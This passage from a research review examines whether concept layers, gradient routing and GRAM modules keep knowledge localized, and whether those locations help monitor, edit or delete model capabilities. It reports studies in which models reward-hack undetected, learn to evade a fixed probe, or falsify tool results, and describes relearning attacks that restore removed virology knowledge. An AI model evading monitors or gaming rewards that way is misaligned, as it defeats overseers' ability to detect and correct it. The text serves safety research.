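Madsen and colleagues kept their concept losses on through almost all of Steerling-8B's training and measured the same four metrics after each stage.

| Metric | Better if | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Concept independence loss | Lower | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
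| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Known concept alignment | Higher | 3.730 | 3.770 | 3.810 |

The independence loss, which measures covariance between the known and unknown parts, had already caused trouble during pretraining. It stayed low for most of the run, then rose sharply in the final third and peaked at about 2.7. Madsen and colleagues compared the timing of the rise with their training schedules and found two changes over the same period. The typical share of hidden tokens in each text had climbed from 20% towards 80%, leaving the model little context from which to predict concepts. Teacher forcing, which replaces predicted concepts with ideal ones, had also decreased. The researchers conclude that these changes led the two heads to rely on overlapping information. Their trial runs with 1 billion parameters had not shown this problem.

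Mid-training partly tested that explanation. It went back to masking a uniformly random fraction of each text, from none to all, but phased out teacher forcing completely. The independence loss fell by 19%, so a lack of teacher forcing is probably not enough to entangle the heads. Heavy masking seems to be the more important cause. However, Madsen and colleagues also changed the independence loss and limited the number of active concepts, and either change could explain the improvement.

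For instruction tuning, they labelled the conversations with concepts too, and applied the concept, reconstruction and independence losses to the assistant's final reply in each one. The independence loss nearly doubled, ending above its pretraining peak. (Their text calls this a decrease, but they correctly interpret it as more overlap.) They say the cause is unclear. One suggestion is that concepts are harder to predict in conversations, because an assistant's reply often involves different concepts from the user's message, while neighbouring passages of a web page tend to share theirs. Another possibility is that the known and unknown parts grew. The loss rises with the fourth power of their size, so making both parts 17% larger would account for the whole increase, even if they were no more correlated.

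Alignment and contribution both improved at every stage, so the named concepts kept their vocabulary. The published concept loss is too coarse to show whether the concepts still activated at the right times.

These results show that a developer can maintain the structure by continuing to train for it, but not whether it would last without that training. The three losses were off only during four mid-training phases of 90 steps each, when Madsen and colleagues taught the model to respond to steering. Even then, two other losses trained the named activations and the words they favour, and there are no published metrics from just before and after those phases.

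*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* imposes the structure during post-training. It freezes the original model, trains only the added neurons, and keeps gradient routing active until reinforcement learning ends, so the structure has to survive further training only if the model is trained again afterward.

### What could happen when the losses stop

No one appears to have published an experiment that continues training a concept bottleneck, an interchange-trained network or a gradient-routed model without its special losses or masks, then checks whether the concepts remain in their designated locations. Roland and colleagues list this among the limitations of GRAM, and say that instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback could either strengthen or erode the separation between its modules. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any production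 model, so there is no practical experience either.

The methods don't guarantee that the structure will survive further training. Geiger and colleagues proved that a causal model is a causal abstraction of a network when the interchange loss is zero, but the proof applies to one particular set of weights and no longer holds once training changes them. In a jointly trained concept bottleneck, the concept loss limits how far the task loss can move apart the black-wing scores of two species that both have black wings. If further training drops the concept loss, the task loss can separate those scores freely.

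Fine-tuning after gradient routing can disturb existing knowledge, and it can also add new knowledge outside the designated location. Suppose routing has left the two-neuron network with a contribution of 1.5 from neuron 1, the designated location, and 0.5 from neuron 2. New virology data now require an output of 3, and the developer has stopped masking gradients. If only the weights leading into the two neurons can change, and all other weights equal 1, both neurons receive the same gradient. Each contribution therefore grows by half of the missing amount, to 2 and 1. Deleting neuron 1 now leaves 1 instead of 0.5, because half of the new knowledge is in neuron 2, although the old knowledge has not moved. In a real network, absorption might direct a larger share of the new knowledge to the designated location.

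In Steerling-8B, the main danger is that the known head, which handles the named concepts, stays almost unchanged while the hidden state it reads keeps changing. The residual cancels any change in the known part, so without residual dropout the language modelling loss would give the known head no gradient, assuming the software lets gradients pass through the residual. The head would then be like a probe trained on one version of a model and applied to the next, a case researchers have tested.

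### How far concepts move in ordinary models

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two models built from the same base: an instruction-tuned chat model and a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on examples prepared with its reasoning model R1. The direction from harmless to harmful prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes worked about as well as before. Their AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, changed by −0.011 to +0.027, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a separate set of prompts.

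A probe can still work after this much rotation because it still captures most of the difference between the two groups. In the DeepSeek models, rotation alone would have left 82% to 86% of the separation along the probe's direction, but the measured figure was 88% to 98%.

The same rotation would matter more for a location meant to be the only one holding a concept. Suppose virology is initially represented by a single neuron, and its direction then rotates by 35 degrees. The neuron keeps 82% of the gap between virology texts and other texts, so a detector that reads it could still work. But a gap 57% as large as the original now appears in other directions, and zeroing the neuron doesn't remove it. Detecting a concept after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a developer could still remove it.

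The results might also have been worse for a subtler concept. Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful, so they partly detect alarming language, and fine-tuning is unlikely to change how a model represents that. Other interpretability tools have transferred less consistently. Tsatsos cites work by Kissane and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders on base models and applied them to the corresponding chat models. On Mistral-7B, the transferred autoencoder preserved 98.85% of the chat model's predictive performance, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model itself. On the first 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the transferred autoencoder reconstructed activations poorly.

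The kind of training also matters. In a preliminary check, Tsatsos found that the available reinforcement learning checkpoints had barely moved from their base models. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment (2026)* similarly reports that supervised fine-tuning shrank the distance between examples with and without certain concepts, while reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers preserved it. These changes in distance correlated strongly with changes in the models' behaviour. However, *Capsule Lens (2026)* tracked concept axes in the vision-language model Qwen2-VL over 200 steps of reinforcement learning and found clear drift, mostly in layer 27, the deepest of the five layers shown. If late layers drift most in other models too, this would be a concern for designs such as Steerling-8B and PRISM, which put their readable parts after the last layer.

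Whether a concept stays where a developer put it may also depend on which part of a layer holds it. *Navigating by Old Maps (2026)* found that the components responsible for a task shift during post-training. Skills that depend mainly on attention moved readily, while factual knowledge in MLP blocks tended to stay in the same components but change within them. This is somewhat encouraging for gradient routing, which usually confines knowledge to MLP neurons, but less so for localizing a skill such as deception.

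### Still readable, no longer used

Fine-tuning can also leave a concept readable while changing whether the network uses it. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled? (2026)* measured both readability and use in controlled experiments. After supervised fine-tuning, one component of the model's internal state was as easy to decode as before (a score of 0.98), but the model's decisions had largely stopped depending on it (0.15). Reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for departing from the original model reached the same reward and kept the dependence score at 1.00. Without the penalty, reinforcement learning also produced decisions that did not depend on the component.

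In larger models, *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned (2026)* similarly concludes that post-training mostly changes how models use the information they encode and leaves that information in place. Its clearest example is the language model Yi, in which a probe could detect politically sensitive content although the model did not censor it. *Many Biases, One Circuit (2026)* lists earlier studies in which fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism, added a thin layer on top of it, or bypassed it. After fine-tuning, a probe could therefore still detect a concept in its designated location even if the network no longer used that location.

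Imposed structure is less likely to survive when training rewards a model for avoiding a readout. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability (2026)*, a model trained against a fixed probe learned to shift its activations until the probe no longer flagged harmful text. Its activations for harmful and harmless text remained separable, so a new probe could have told them apart. Any training that penalises the contents of a designated location creates the same incentive, whereas ordinary instruction tuning does not.

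### Keeping structure in place

Freezing everything outside the designated location would prevent the rest of the network from learning its own copy of a concept, but would also limit what post-training can teach. *Train Separately, Merge Together (2026)* post-trained separate expert modules for different domains and found that both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning required changes to the shared layers.

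Keeping the original loss during further training may not be the best solution either. *Router Prior Bias (2026)* studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many expert blocks. Pretraining usually includes a loss that spreads tokens evenly over the experts. In post-training, the models performed worse with this loss than with a mild penalty for departing from the routing pattern they had already learned. The experts had no roles assigned in advance, so this is only an analogy for concept layers. Still, a developer could similarly penalise large departures from a concept layer's earlier activations, which would not require concept labels on the new data.

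### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could take a model with a designated virology location and an otherwise identical model without one, and put copies of both through the same instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. One copy of the structured model would keep its losses or masks, and another would drop them. In the ordinary model, researchers would use a probe to find a virology direction before fine-tuning began. At regular intervals, they would check four things:

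- whether the original neuron, direction or module still responds to virology in new text
- whether new probes find more virology information in the rest of the network than before
- how much deleting the location raises the loss on virology, compared with other subjects
- whether changing the location's contents still has the expected effect on the output

The most useful comparison would be between the structured model, fine-tuned without the losses that imposed its structure, and the ordinary model. If the designated location drifted as much as the direction the probe found in the ordinary model, imposing the location would not have made it more durable. Researchers should also run the experiment with and without virology in the fine-tuning data, to distinguish old knowledge that moves from new knowledge that is stored elsewhere.

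### Does removed knowledge come back?

A network with a high loss on biology may have lost its knowledge of biology, or may only have stopped using it. Suppose a group of neurons holds 1,000 facts about viruses, and a single weight controls how strongly the group affects the output. An unlearning method could set that weight to zero, and the network would fail on all 1,000 facts. But training it on one of them would push the weight back up, and the other 999 would return too. If the method deleted the neurons instead, training on one fact would mostly bring back only that fact.

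Researchers can test for the same difference in real networks, which are less tidy, by fine-tuning a model on some text about the removed subject and measuring how quickly it improves on other text. Shilov and colleagues did this with their 254-million-parameter Wikipedia model, fine-tuning all its weights on equal amounts of biology and non-biology text until its biology loss matched that of a model trained on all the data.

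| Method | Biology tokens needed to regain the original loss |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million |
| Weak data filter | 85 million |
| Strict data filter | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 92 million |

The original training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology articles. The masked model needed about two thirds as much biology text to recover, and the RMU model needed about a tenth as much. This suggests that RMU leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place.

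The masked model was slightly worse than the filtered models on other subjects, and this general weakness might itself have slowed its relearning. To check, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with earlier checkpoints of the filtered models whose general loss matched the masked model's. The masked model still took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered one, but its biology loss fell faster at first. They take this as a sign that masking had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

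Cloud and colleagues ran a much smaller relearning test on their 0.7-billion-parameter virology model. After deleting the designated neurons, they fine-tuned the model on ordinary web text for 32 steps to repair the damage. They then trained it for 20 steps on two virology examples and recorded its lowest loss on other virology texts.

| Text | Loss before ablation | Increase after ablation | Increase after repair and retraining |
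|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 2.596 | 1.687 | 0.182 |
| Virology, without the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 1.638 | 0.171 |
| Ordinary web text | 2.925 | 1.939 | 0.032 |

Nearly 90% of the increase on virology disappeared, so most of the initial effect was damage that was easy to repair. The remaining effect was selective, with the model typically giving the correct next token about 17% less probability than before on virology and only 3% less on web text. The gap was almost as large without the routed tokens, so ablation had removed more than the ability to predict 20 particular words. But two examples are a very weak attack, and the comparison doesn't include a filtered model.

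Roland and colleagues tested how well their 800-million-parameter models recovered the removed subjects by fine-tuning them on about 500,000 tokens from each. Besides data filtering and LoRA, they tested MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the text it should forget. The compute ratios below, which they also publish online, are for the removed subjects, so lower is better.

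| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.530 | 0.578 |
| LoRA | 0.514 | 0.560 |
| GRAM | 0.543 | 0.630 |
| MaxEnt | 0.459 | 0.906 |
| Data filtering, half the labels missing | 0.851 | 0.851 |
| GRAM, half the labels missing | 0.600 | 0.760 |

MaxEnt appeared to remove the most, but a little fine-tuning restored nearly all of it. Anthropic describes GRAM as about as resistant as data filtering, which is roughly right, although GRAM's ratio rose nearly twice as much as data filtering's.

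The last two rows qualify the case for absorption. With half the labels missing, GRAM beat filtering by 0.25 before fine-tuning but by only 0.09 afterwards. Much of the knowledge that seemed gone was therefore easy to recover, possibly because the general weights had learned part of it from unlabelled text in a form that relied on the deleted modules.

Recovery became less complete as models grew. At 50 million parameters, fine-tuning brought both the filtered model and the GRAM model up to the level of an ordinary model. At 5 billion, both reached a ratio of 0.45. But the attack used the same amount of text at every size, while the training set grew with the model. If the data kept the proportions of the 800-million-parameter experiment, the attack text was about 20% of the size of the original text on each subject for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the largest. The trend doesn't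 show that large models would resist an attack that grew in proportion to their training data. Roland and colleagues expect a better-resourced attacker to recover some of the knowledge even from filtered models.

All of these tests assume that the attacker doesn't have the deleted parameters. GRAM also lets a developer keep a module and switch it off for most users, which gives much less protection if the weights leak. Roland and colleagues found that gradually turning a module's contribution back up restores performance on its subject to the ordinary model's level. Anyone with the complete weights could do this without training, so a developer who plans to publish a model has to delete the module first.

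## Does a known location help to monitor a model?

A developer who keeps a designated module instead of deleting it can also monitor its activity. Cloud and colleagues propose this as a use for gradient routing. If the module holds a dangerous capability, strong activity would show that the model is using that capability, and the developer could block the request or check whether the user has permission. A designated neuron could work the same way, triggering an alarm whenever its activation exceeds a threshold. Such monitors would be useful because many current ones read the model's visible reasoning, which the UK AI Security Institute found is becoming harder to rely on in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

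A probe can already raise this kind of alarm on an ordinary model, and a developer can refit it when new forms of misuse appear. A designated location is worth the extra work only if monitoring it catches more misuse or makes the absence of an alarm more informative. The latter would be true if training had made the network unable to act on the concept without activating that location.

### When no alarm means no virology

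Monitoring a known location is reliable only if the concept cannot affect the model's output by another route. In Steerling-8B it can, because the residual supplies whatever the concepts leave out. If the known head fails to recognise an unusual virology text, the model is just as likely to write "pathogen", but the monitor raises no alarm.

Keeping the unnamed channels' contribution small would help, but a small average may not be enough. The metric that Madsen and colleagues report is an average, and it counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones. The unnamed channels could matter little for most text and still matter a great deal on the rare inputs the monitor is meant to catch. A yes-or-no concept also takes up very little room, so even a small channel could carry one.

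The activation must also keep its meaning on new inputs. Tsatsos found that a probe threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another. Trained concept layers have similar problems. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) used one to detect toxic text, but it still flagged some strongly dismissive but non-toxic comments and handled identity framing poorly. Adding a gate after training nearly halved how much the toxicity score changed when researchers substituted one identity for another. Concept leakage can also cause false alarms, and further training may shift a concept's direction while the threshold stays the same.

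### Topics, capabilities and dispositions

Most of Steerling-8B's named concepts are topics, so an alarm on the virology concept would go off for a student's essay on viruses as well as for a request to misuse one. Even the model's few alignment labels describe the content of text. A deception label would fit a news story about fraud, even though a model predicting the story's next word isn't deceiving anyone.

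Steerling-8B also uses only the 32 most active known concepts at each position. A monitor should read the activations before this cut, or a concept could appear absent just because 32 others were stronger.

A gradient-routed module is closer to what monitoring requires, because it can hold a capability. But a cybersecurity module would presumably be active for both defenders and attackers. Cloud and colleagues speculate that developers could localize a disposition (a tendency to behave in a certain way) separately from capabilities. The disposition to hack maliciously might then have its own location, even though it draws on the same skills as legitimate security work.

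The module's raw activity may also be a poor measure of whether the model is using it, because routing alone does not limit which inputs a module responds to. In Selective Gradient Masking, the reserved weights are set to zero on labelled retain data, so training never penalizes a strong response to ordinary text such as a recipe. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, the forget adapter also learns from every attempt that the monitor doesn't flag, including honest ones. The paper warns that skills useful for the intended task may end up in the adapter.

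A better signal might be how much the model's output changes when the module is switched off. If the output probabilities barely change, the module is contributing little to that answer. This comparison requires running the model twice and would still miss any part of the capability that the general weights had learned.

A search found no tests of module activity as a detector. The closest experiment is a toy one by Cloud and colleagues, in which an agent moves around a five-by-five grid containing a diamond and a ghost. The agent has one expert module for each target and a gate that sets how much each module contributes. When information about which target the agent reached is available, training updates only the matching expert and adjusts the gate to favour it. The gate's value could therefore indicate that the agent is heading for the ghost. But Cloud and colleagues used the gate to steer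 the agent and measured how well the steered agent performed, not how reliably the gate's value indicated where the agent was heading.

### Designated neurons and probes

The search also found no direct comparison between a concept location trained in advance and a probe fitted to an ordinary model for harmful content, deception or reward hacking. The closest result is from *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, in which Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B into a chatbot with four designated neurons. Two indicate whether the user's query is benign or harmful, and the other two control the reply. The chatbot detected harmful queries with 99.96% accuracy on the test set.

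Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well such a detector would work in use, where harmful queries are rare. If 1 query in 10,000 is harmful, and the neuron flags all of these but also 0.04% of the rest, then out of a million queries it would flag 100 harmful ones and about 400 benign ones. Sun and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate or compare the neuron with a probe. Their chatbot's data also came from two datasets, so if most of the harmful queries were in one of them, the neuron could have scored well partly by responding to that dataset's style.

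On ordinary topics and sentiment, concept neurons came within 0.6 percentage points of the accuracy of a standard classifier, a fully fine-tuned Llama3-8B, on all four datasets, and were slightly more accurate on two. Monitoring a designated location can therefore be about as accurate as using a strong conventional classifier, at least on text like the training data. Leaving out the adversarial training, which is meant to keep concepts out of the residual channel, changed accuracy by less than 0.4 points, so high detection accuracy is not evidence that the rest of the network lacks a copy of the concept.

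*AgentDecept* (2026) also tested probes, on agents that use software tools and sometimes falsify what they have done. The probes read the activations of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, while it processed transcripts of another, Gemini. The falsification probe had a high AUC of 0.979, but it missed many cases once the researchers limited false alarms.

| Target | AUC | False alarms on neutral turns | Share detected |
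|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 0.979 | 2% | 56.8% |
| Falsification | 0.979 | 1% | 18.9% |
| Falsification, concealment or equivocation | 0.943 | 2% | 35.9% |

The probes read a second model's reaction to a transcript, so these figures don't show what a probe could find inside the deceiving model. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that monitors of a model's internal state did no better than the model's own behaviour when both had the same false-alarm rate.

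*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes linear probes, designed for production use, that check a reply for harmful content as the model writes it. The probes average their scores over consecutive tokens so that one stray high value doesn't trigger an alarm. Their training loss heavily penalises confident false alarms, because a single flag blocks the rest of the reply.

Steerling-8B's concept loss differs in that many weak activations across a chunk can satisfy it. Averaging these activations would still give a weak signal. Anyone using its concepts as alarms would probably need another way to combine the activations, and might end up training a small classifier on them, which would itself be a probe.

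For a fair comparison, researchers would train a model with a designated location and an ordinary model on the same text, then fit a probe to the ordinary model using the same concept labels. They would compare detection rates at the same false-alarm rate, on inputs unlike the training data. They should also fit a probe to the rest of the first model. If this probe caught cases that the designated location missed, the lack of an alarm at that location would not show that the concept was absent.

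### The labels that deception would need

Whether a text is about virology depends only on the text, but whether a statement is a lie also depends on what the speaker believes. If a coding model reports that a program passed its tests when the log shows a failure, the report is false, but it is a lie only if the model understood the log.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) distinguishes contextual falsehoods, which anyone can identify from the context, from introspective ones, which depend on the model's own beliefs. Contextual falsehoods are much easier to label in large numbers, and the same dataset works for every model. The paper trains probes on them and reports that the probes detect sabotage effectively and catch deception the model never put into words. The same labels might work for a designated location. Reward hacking is even easier to label, because a developer can often check whether a model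 tampered with a test without knowing what it believed.

Real examples of deception are scarce, so researchers often stage them by telling a model to lie. A location trained on these examples may respond to the instruction, or to the style of role-play, instead of to deception. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) cites probes that detected strategic deception in a 70-billion-parameter model with an AUC between 0.96 and 0.999, but argues that such successes depend on a conflict between what the model represents as true and what it says. A model that believed its harmful behaviour was right would have no such conflict. It would not be deceiving anyone, so even a perfect deception neuron would stay inactive.

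One remedy is to label what the model does instead of what the text contains. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) takes this approach because a probe trained to separate harmful inputs from safe ones might only learn to recognise weapons. Its positive examples are harmful requests that the model refused, and its negative examples are safe requests that it answered, so the probe could still separate them by content alone. Harmful requests that the model answered and safe ones that it refused would help to show whether the probe detects refusal or harmful content, but the researchers discarded them. They check whether the candidate neurons affect behaviour at a later stage, by altering activations.

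Gradient routing also needs labels while the network is learning the concept, as *Selective modularity* (2025), a research agenda by two of the method's developers, points out. This is a problem for honesty, because a model in pretraining is predicting text that other people wrote and has little behaviour of its own to label as honest or dishonest. A probe fitted later, or an adapter added during reinforcement learning, can use examples of the model's own behaviour. The agenda leaves open whether routing synthetic examples of honesty or deception would be enough to localize those concepts.

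### When the reading becomes a training target

A concept loss trains a location to give accurate readings. Penalising high readings rewards low ones even when they are inaccurate, so models can learn to keep the readings low without changing the behaviour the monitor was meant to detect.

A monitor that misses some kinds of cheating can give misleading results. In one reinforcement learning experiment in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, an 8-billion-parameter model solved arithmetic puzzles, and the monitor detected only one kind of cheating. Penalising flagged attempts eliminated that kind, so a developer relying on the monitor would have seen no cheating. But the model then cheated on about 26% of attempts in a way the monitor missed, and the size of the penalty made little difference.

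Gradient routing leaves the reward unchanged, so the model gets no extra reward for avoiding detection. Before the researchers deleted the forget adapter, the model used the detectable cheat on up to 38% of attempts, and undetectable cheats were no more common than before training. The monitor's readings therefore remained informative, but nobody should deploy the model in that state. Deleting the adapter also removes the location a developer might have wanted to watch.

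This protection is limited, because a model that does find an undetected cheat still earns the full reward, and the update reaches both adapters. The researchers also chose settings in which penalties were known to fail, so they can't say how often penalties fail in practice. In their six smaller environments, they did penalise flagged cheating in some of the training, using the model without the forget adapter. *Selective modularity* describes a trade-off in which penalising detected misbehaviour gives developers more influence over what a model does, but also creates an incentive towards misbehaviour that they can't detect.

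Penalties on internal readings can work. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the model evaded a fixed probe. When researchers kept updating the probe as the model changed, the model gave harmful answers less often and became more honest, and a newly trained probe could still detect the property. A concept layer might benefit similarly if its concept loss stayed on while a penalty applied, because fresh labels would keep correcting the reading. But the labels would have to cover the model's current behaviour, since old examples might not include what it had learned to do instead.

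## Does a known location help to edit or remove behaviour?

An edit has to change what the model does with a concept without changing anything else, whereas a monitor only has to read the concept's location correctly. Developers have tried edits that strengthen or weaken a concept, delete a model's knowledge of a subject, or remove one behaviour while keeping another.

### Turning a concept up

Madsen and colleagues steer Steerling-8B by taking a named concept's embedding, scaling it to a length of 1, and adding a multiple of it to the hidden state wherever the model has yet to fill in a token. They add it at every transformer layer from a chosen one upward, so the push accumulates on its way to the concept module. Some directions move the output more than others, so they set the strength γ separately for each concept:

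γ = τ / (the largest rise in any token's logit that the direction can cause)

With the same τ, every concept then raises the logit of its favourite word by the same amount for each unit of push.

Developers can steer an ordinary model in the same way, but they first have to estimate a direction from its activations. Steerling-8B learns its directions during training, but it uses them only after the last layer, and pretraining does not train the earlier layers to respond when one of these directions appears.

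To test steering, Madsen and colleagues sampled 72 concepts and had the model continue a fixed prompt for 128 tokens. A language model rated each continuation from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and, separately, on how well it read. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either one is low. In the prompting condition, they put the concept's name and description before the prompt instead of steering.

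| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering the pretrained model expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but produced much worse text. Roughly one concept in three never activated at any strength, so steering may not work for a third or more of the less common concepts. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) had earlier tested steering on 100 concepts, with 20 prompts for each. Steering reached a combined score of 0.997, but Nguyen did not compare it with prompting.

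### Training the model to respond

Madsen and colleagues concluded that the model had no way to respond to steering because it had never encountered any in pretraining. They therefore added two losses in mid-training, using text in which each token had its own concept labels. While they injected a concept's direction at the tokens that expressed it, the losses were:

- the respond loss, −log k, where k is the concept's activation at that token
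- the express loss, −log P, where P is the total probability the model gives to words typical of the concept

The respond loss is 3.0 if injecting virology gives its neuron an activation of only 0.05, and 0.05 if the activation reaches 0.95. But a high activation doesn't guarantee that the model writes about viruses. The express loss is 4.6 if words such as "virus" and "infection" have a combined probability of 1%, and 0.7 if that probability rises to 50%.

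The combined score rose from 1.020 to 1.148 over mid-training, but the steering losses explain only part of the increase. In a shorter trial on 10 billion tokens, the score reached 1.088 without them and 1.189 with them. The full run ended with a lower score than the trial with steering losses, possibly because its steering phases came near the start and a long stretch of ordinary training followed. The two runs also used different data.

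Even after mid-training, steering scored slightly lower than prompting had on the weaker pretrained model. Madsen and colleagues don't report a prompting score for the mid-trained model, and that score might well have improved too. They also don't compare Steerling-8B's learned directions with directions estimated from an ordinary model, so the results don't show that designating the concepts in advance made steering work better.

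The combined score can also hide texts that do well on one measure and badly on the other. If half the continuations scored 2 for concept and 0 for quality, and the other half the reverse, both averages would be 1 and so would the combined score, even though every text scored 0 on one measure. When Madsen and colleagues instead calculated the harmonic mean for each text and averaged the results, the mid-trained model scored 0.963.

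### Turning a concept down

Subtracting a concept's direction can promote unrelated words. In the earlier two-number example, the formal-tone direction is (0, 1), and the logits are 2.9 for "pathogen" and 0.9 for "germ". Each unit of the direction adds 2 to the logit for "pathogen" and lowers the logit for "germ" by 0.5. Subtracting one unit therefore lowers "pathogen" to 0.9, as intended, but raises "germ" to 1.4. Madsen and colleagues found that subtracting the direction for a concept about publishing promoted words such as "problem" and "breakpoints".

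To fix this, they subtract only positive contributions, which leaves "germ" at 0.9. They combine this change to the logits with a negative push inside the transformer. The scores above measure only how well steering adds a concept, but a developer worried about safety will more often want to remove one.

### Steering on safety tasks

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that steering cut the share of test prompts that produced a harmful answer from 80% to 29%. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, self-harm and manipulation. One steering technique suppressed the concepts active in a harmful answer. Another recorded the concept activations for the sentence "I cannot help with that" and imposed them on the response to a harmful prompt.

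Imposing a refusal easily prevents harmful answers, but the same activations would presumably make the model refuse a cooking question too, so a developer would need a separate detector to decide when to apply them. Guide Labs gives no figures for needless refusals or text quality. It says steering did better than fine-tuning on 10,000 corrective examples, but the fine-tuned model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama, so some of the difference may come from the models themselves.

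An independent test found no benefit from editing concept activations. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to spot medical emergencies in short case descriptions. Steerling-8B caught 47 of the 132 hazardous cases that physicians had written for the test and missed 85. For each case, the researchers chose the 20 concepts most associated with that type of hazard and changed their activations in the concept layer. They also tried steering methods on an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B, using all 144 hazardous cases.

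| Model and edit | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B, random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, patching one layer | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen, direction from caught and missed cases | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Setting hazard concepts to zero seems unlikely to help a model notice hazards, but setting them to high values (the 95th percentile among caught cases) did little better, correcting 19 missed hazards and losing 24 caught ones. Much of the change may be noise, because Basu and colleagues sampled the original answers at random and specify deterministic output only for some of the Qwen experiments. If Steerling-8B had drawn every answer afresh at its original detection rate of 36%, it would have corrected about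 30 missed hazards and lost about 30 caught ones, which is close to the result with random concepts.

The test is therefore better evidence that these edits failed to help than that they did harm. It was also a hard test for Steerling-8B, which Nguyen describes as a base model without instruction tuning. Most of the model's concepts are general topics, not the medical concepts that Basu and colleagues describe. They edited the concept layer, while Madsen and colleagues inject directions throughout the later transformer layers.

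The best result in the table came from a direction that Basu and colleagues found after training, but that direction worked only at high strength. At a strength of 1, it corrected 5 missed hazards, while a random direction corrected 7. The counts leave out benign cases, so they don't show whether the higher strength caused more false alarms.

A probe on Qwen separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUC of 0.982, but the model detected only 45% of the hazards. Basu and colleagues conclude that models encode far more knowledge than they use. The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 benign ones were real patient messages. A probe that detected only the source of each case would reach an AUC of about 0.83.

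### Deleting a subject with GRAM

For knowledge, a developer can remove the parameters that hold it instead of adjusting activations. GRAM, which Roland and colleagues at the research company AE Studio developed with Anthropic and published in July 2026, is the most thoroughly tested design for this. It adds a module of extra neurons to every layer for each dual-use field. If E₁ is a layer's general MLP block and E₂ to E₅ are its modules, the layer computes

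output = E₁(input) + m₂E₂(input) + m₃E₃(input) + m₄E₄(input) + m₅E₅(input)

Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Training works as follows:

1. On virology text, the general block and the virology module both help to make the prediction, while the other modules stay off. The virology module always learns from the text.
2. The general weights are meant to learn little from that text. Anthropic describes them as temporarily frozen, but in the 800-million-parameter model Roland and colleagues froze them on only about half of such batches.
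3. On general text, the general weights always learn. In a fifth of these batches, one randomly chosen module is also on, so that the general weights learn to work with or without it.

After training, a developer can switch on any combination of modules, so a single training run with four fields gives 16 configurations.

The first experiment used two million children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. With the module for alien encounters on, the model predicted those stories about as well as an ordinary model 99% of the way through its training. With the module off, it predicted them about as well as an ordinary model 69% of the way through. Filtering gave almost the same two figures. When Roland and colleagues increased the modules from 4 to 20, the model still kept and removed topics separately, but removal was slightly less complete.

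The second experiment was the 800-million-parameter one described earlier, which used about 40 million tokens on each of the four dual-use subjects and 16 billion tokens of general text. The general text included scientific papers in the same format as the dual-use ones. Without those papers, a model could appear to have lost its knowledge of virology when it had only lost the ability to predict how papers are laid out.

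GRAM and LoRA both removed subjects about as completely as filtering, but they differed more when several modules were on. Turning on the other three modules alongside virology lowered GRAM's virology ratio only from 0.985 to 0.948, while LoRA's fell from 0.951 to 0.780. In the GRAM model, the other three subjects also recovered, with Lisp rising from 0.07 to 0.84, nuclear physics from 0.65 to 0.96 and cybersecurity from 0.76 to 0.95. This is good evidence that the modules can be turned on and off separately, because GRAM had never trained with all four on.

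Removal also appears to be fairly precise within a text. When Roland and colleagues deleted a module, most of the added loss fell on a few words specific to the module's subject. General damage to the model's language would have spread the loss more evenly.

The third experiment compared the methods at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The table shows the average ratio that Roland and colleagues report online for the three subjects removed when only virology remained, and a lower ratio is better.

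| Parameters | Filtering | GRAM | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.665 | 0.704 | 0.652 |
| 800 million | 0.491 | 0.494 | 0.476 |
| 5 billion | 0.419 | 0.420 | 0.410 |

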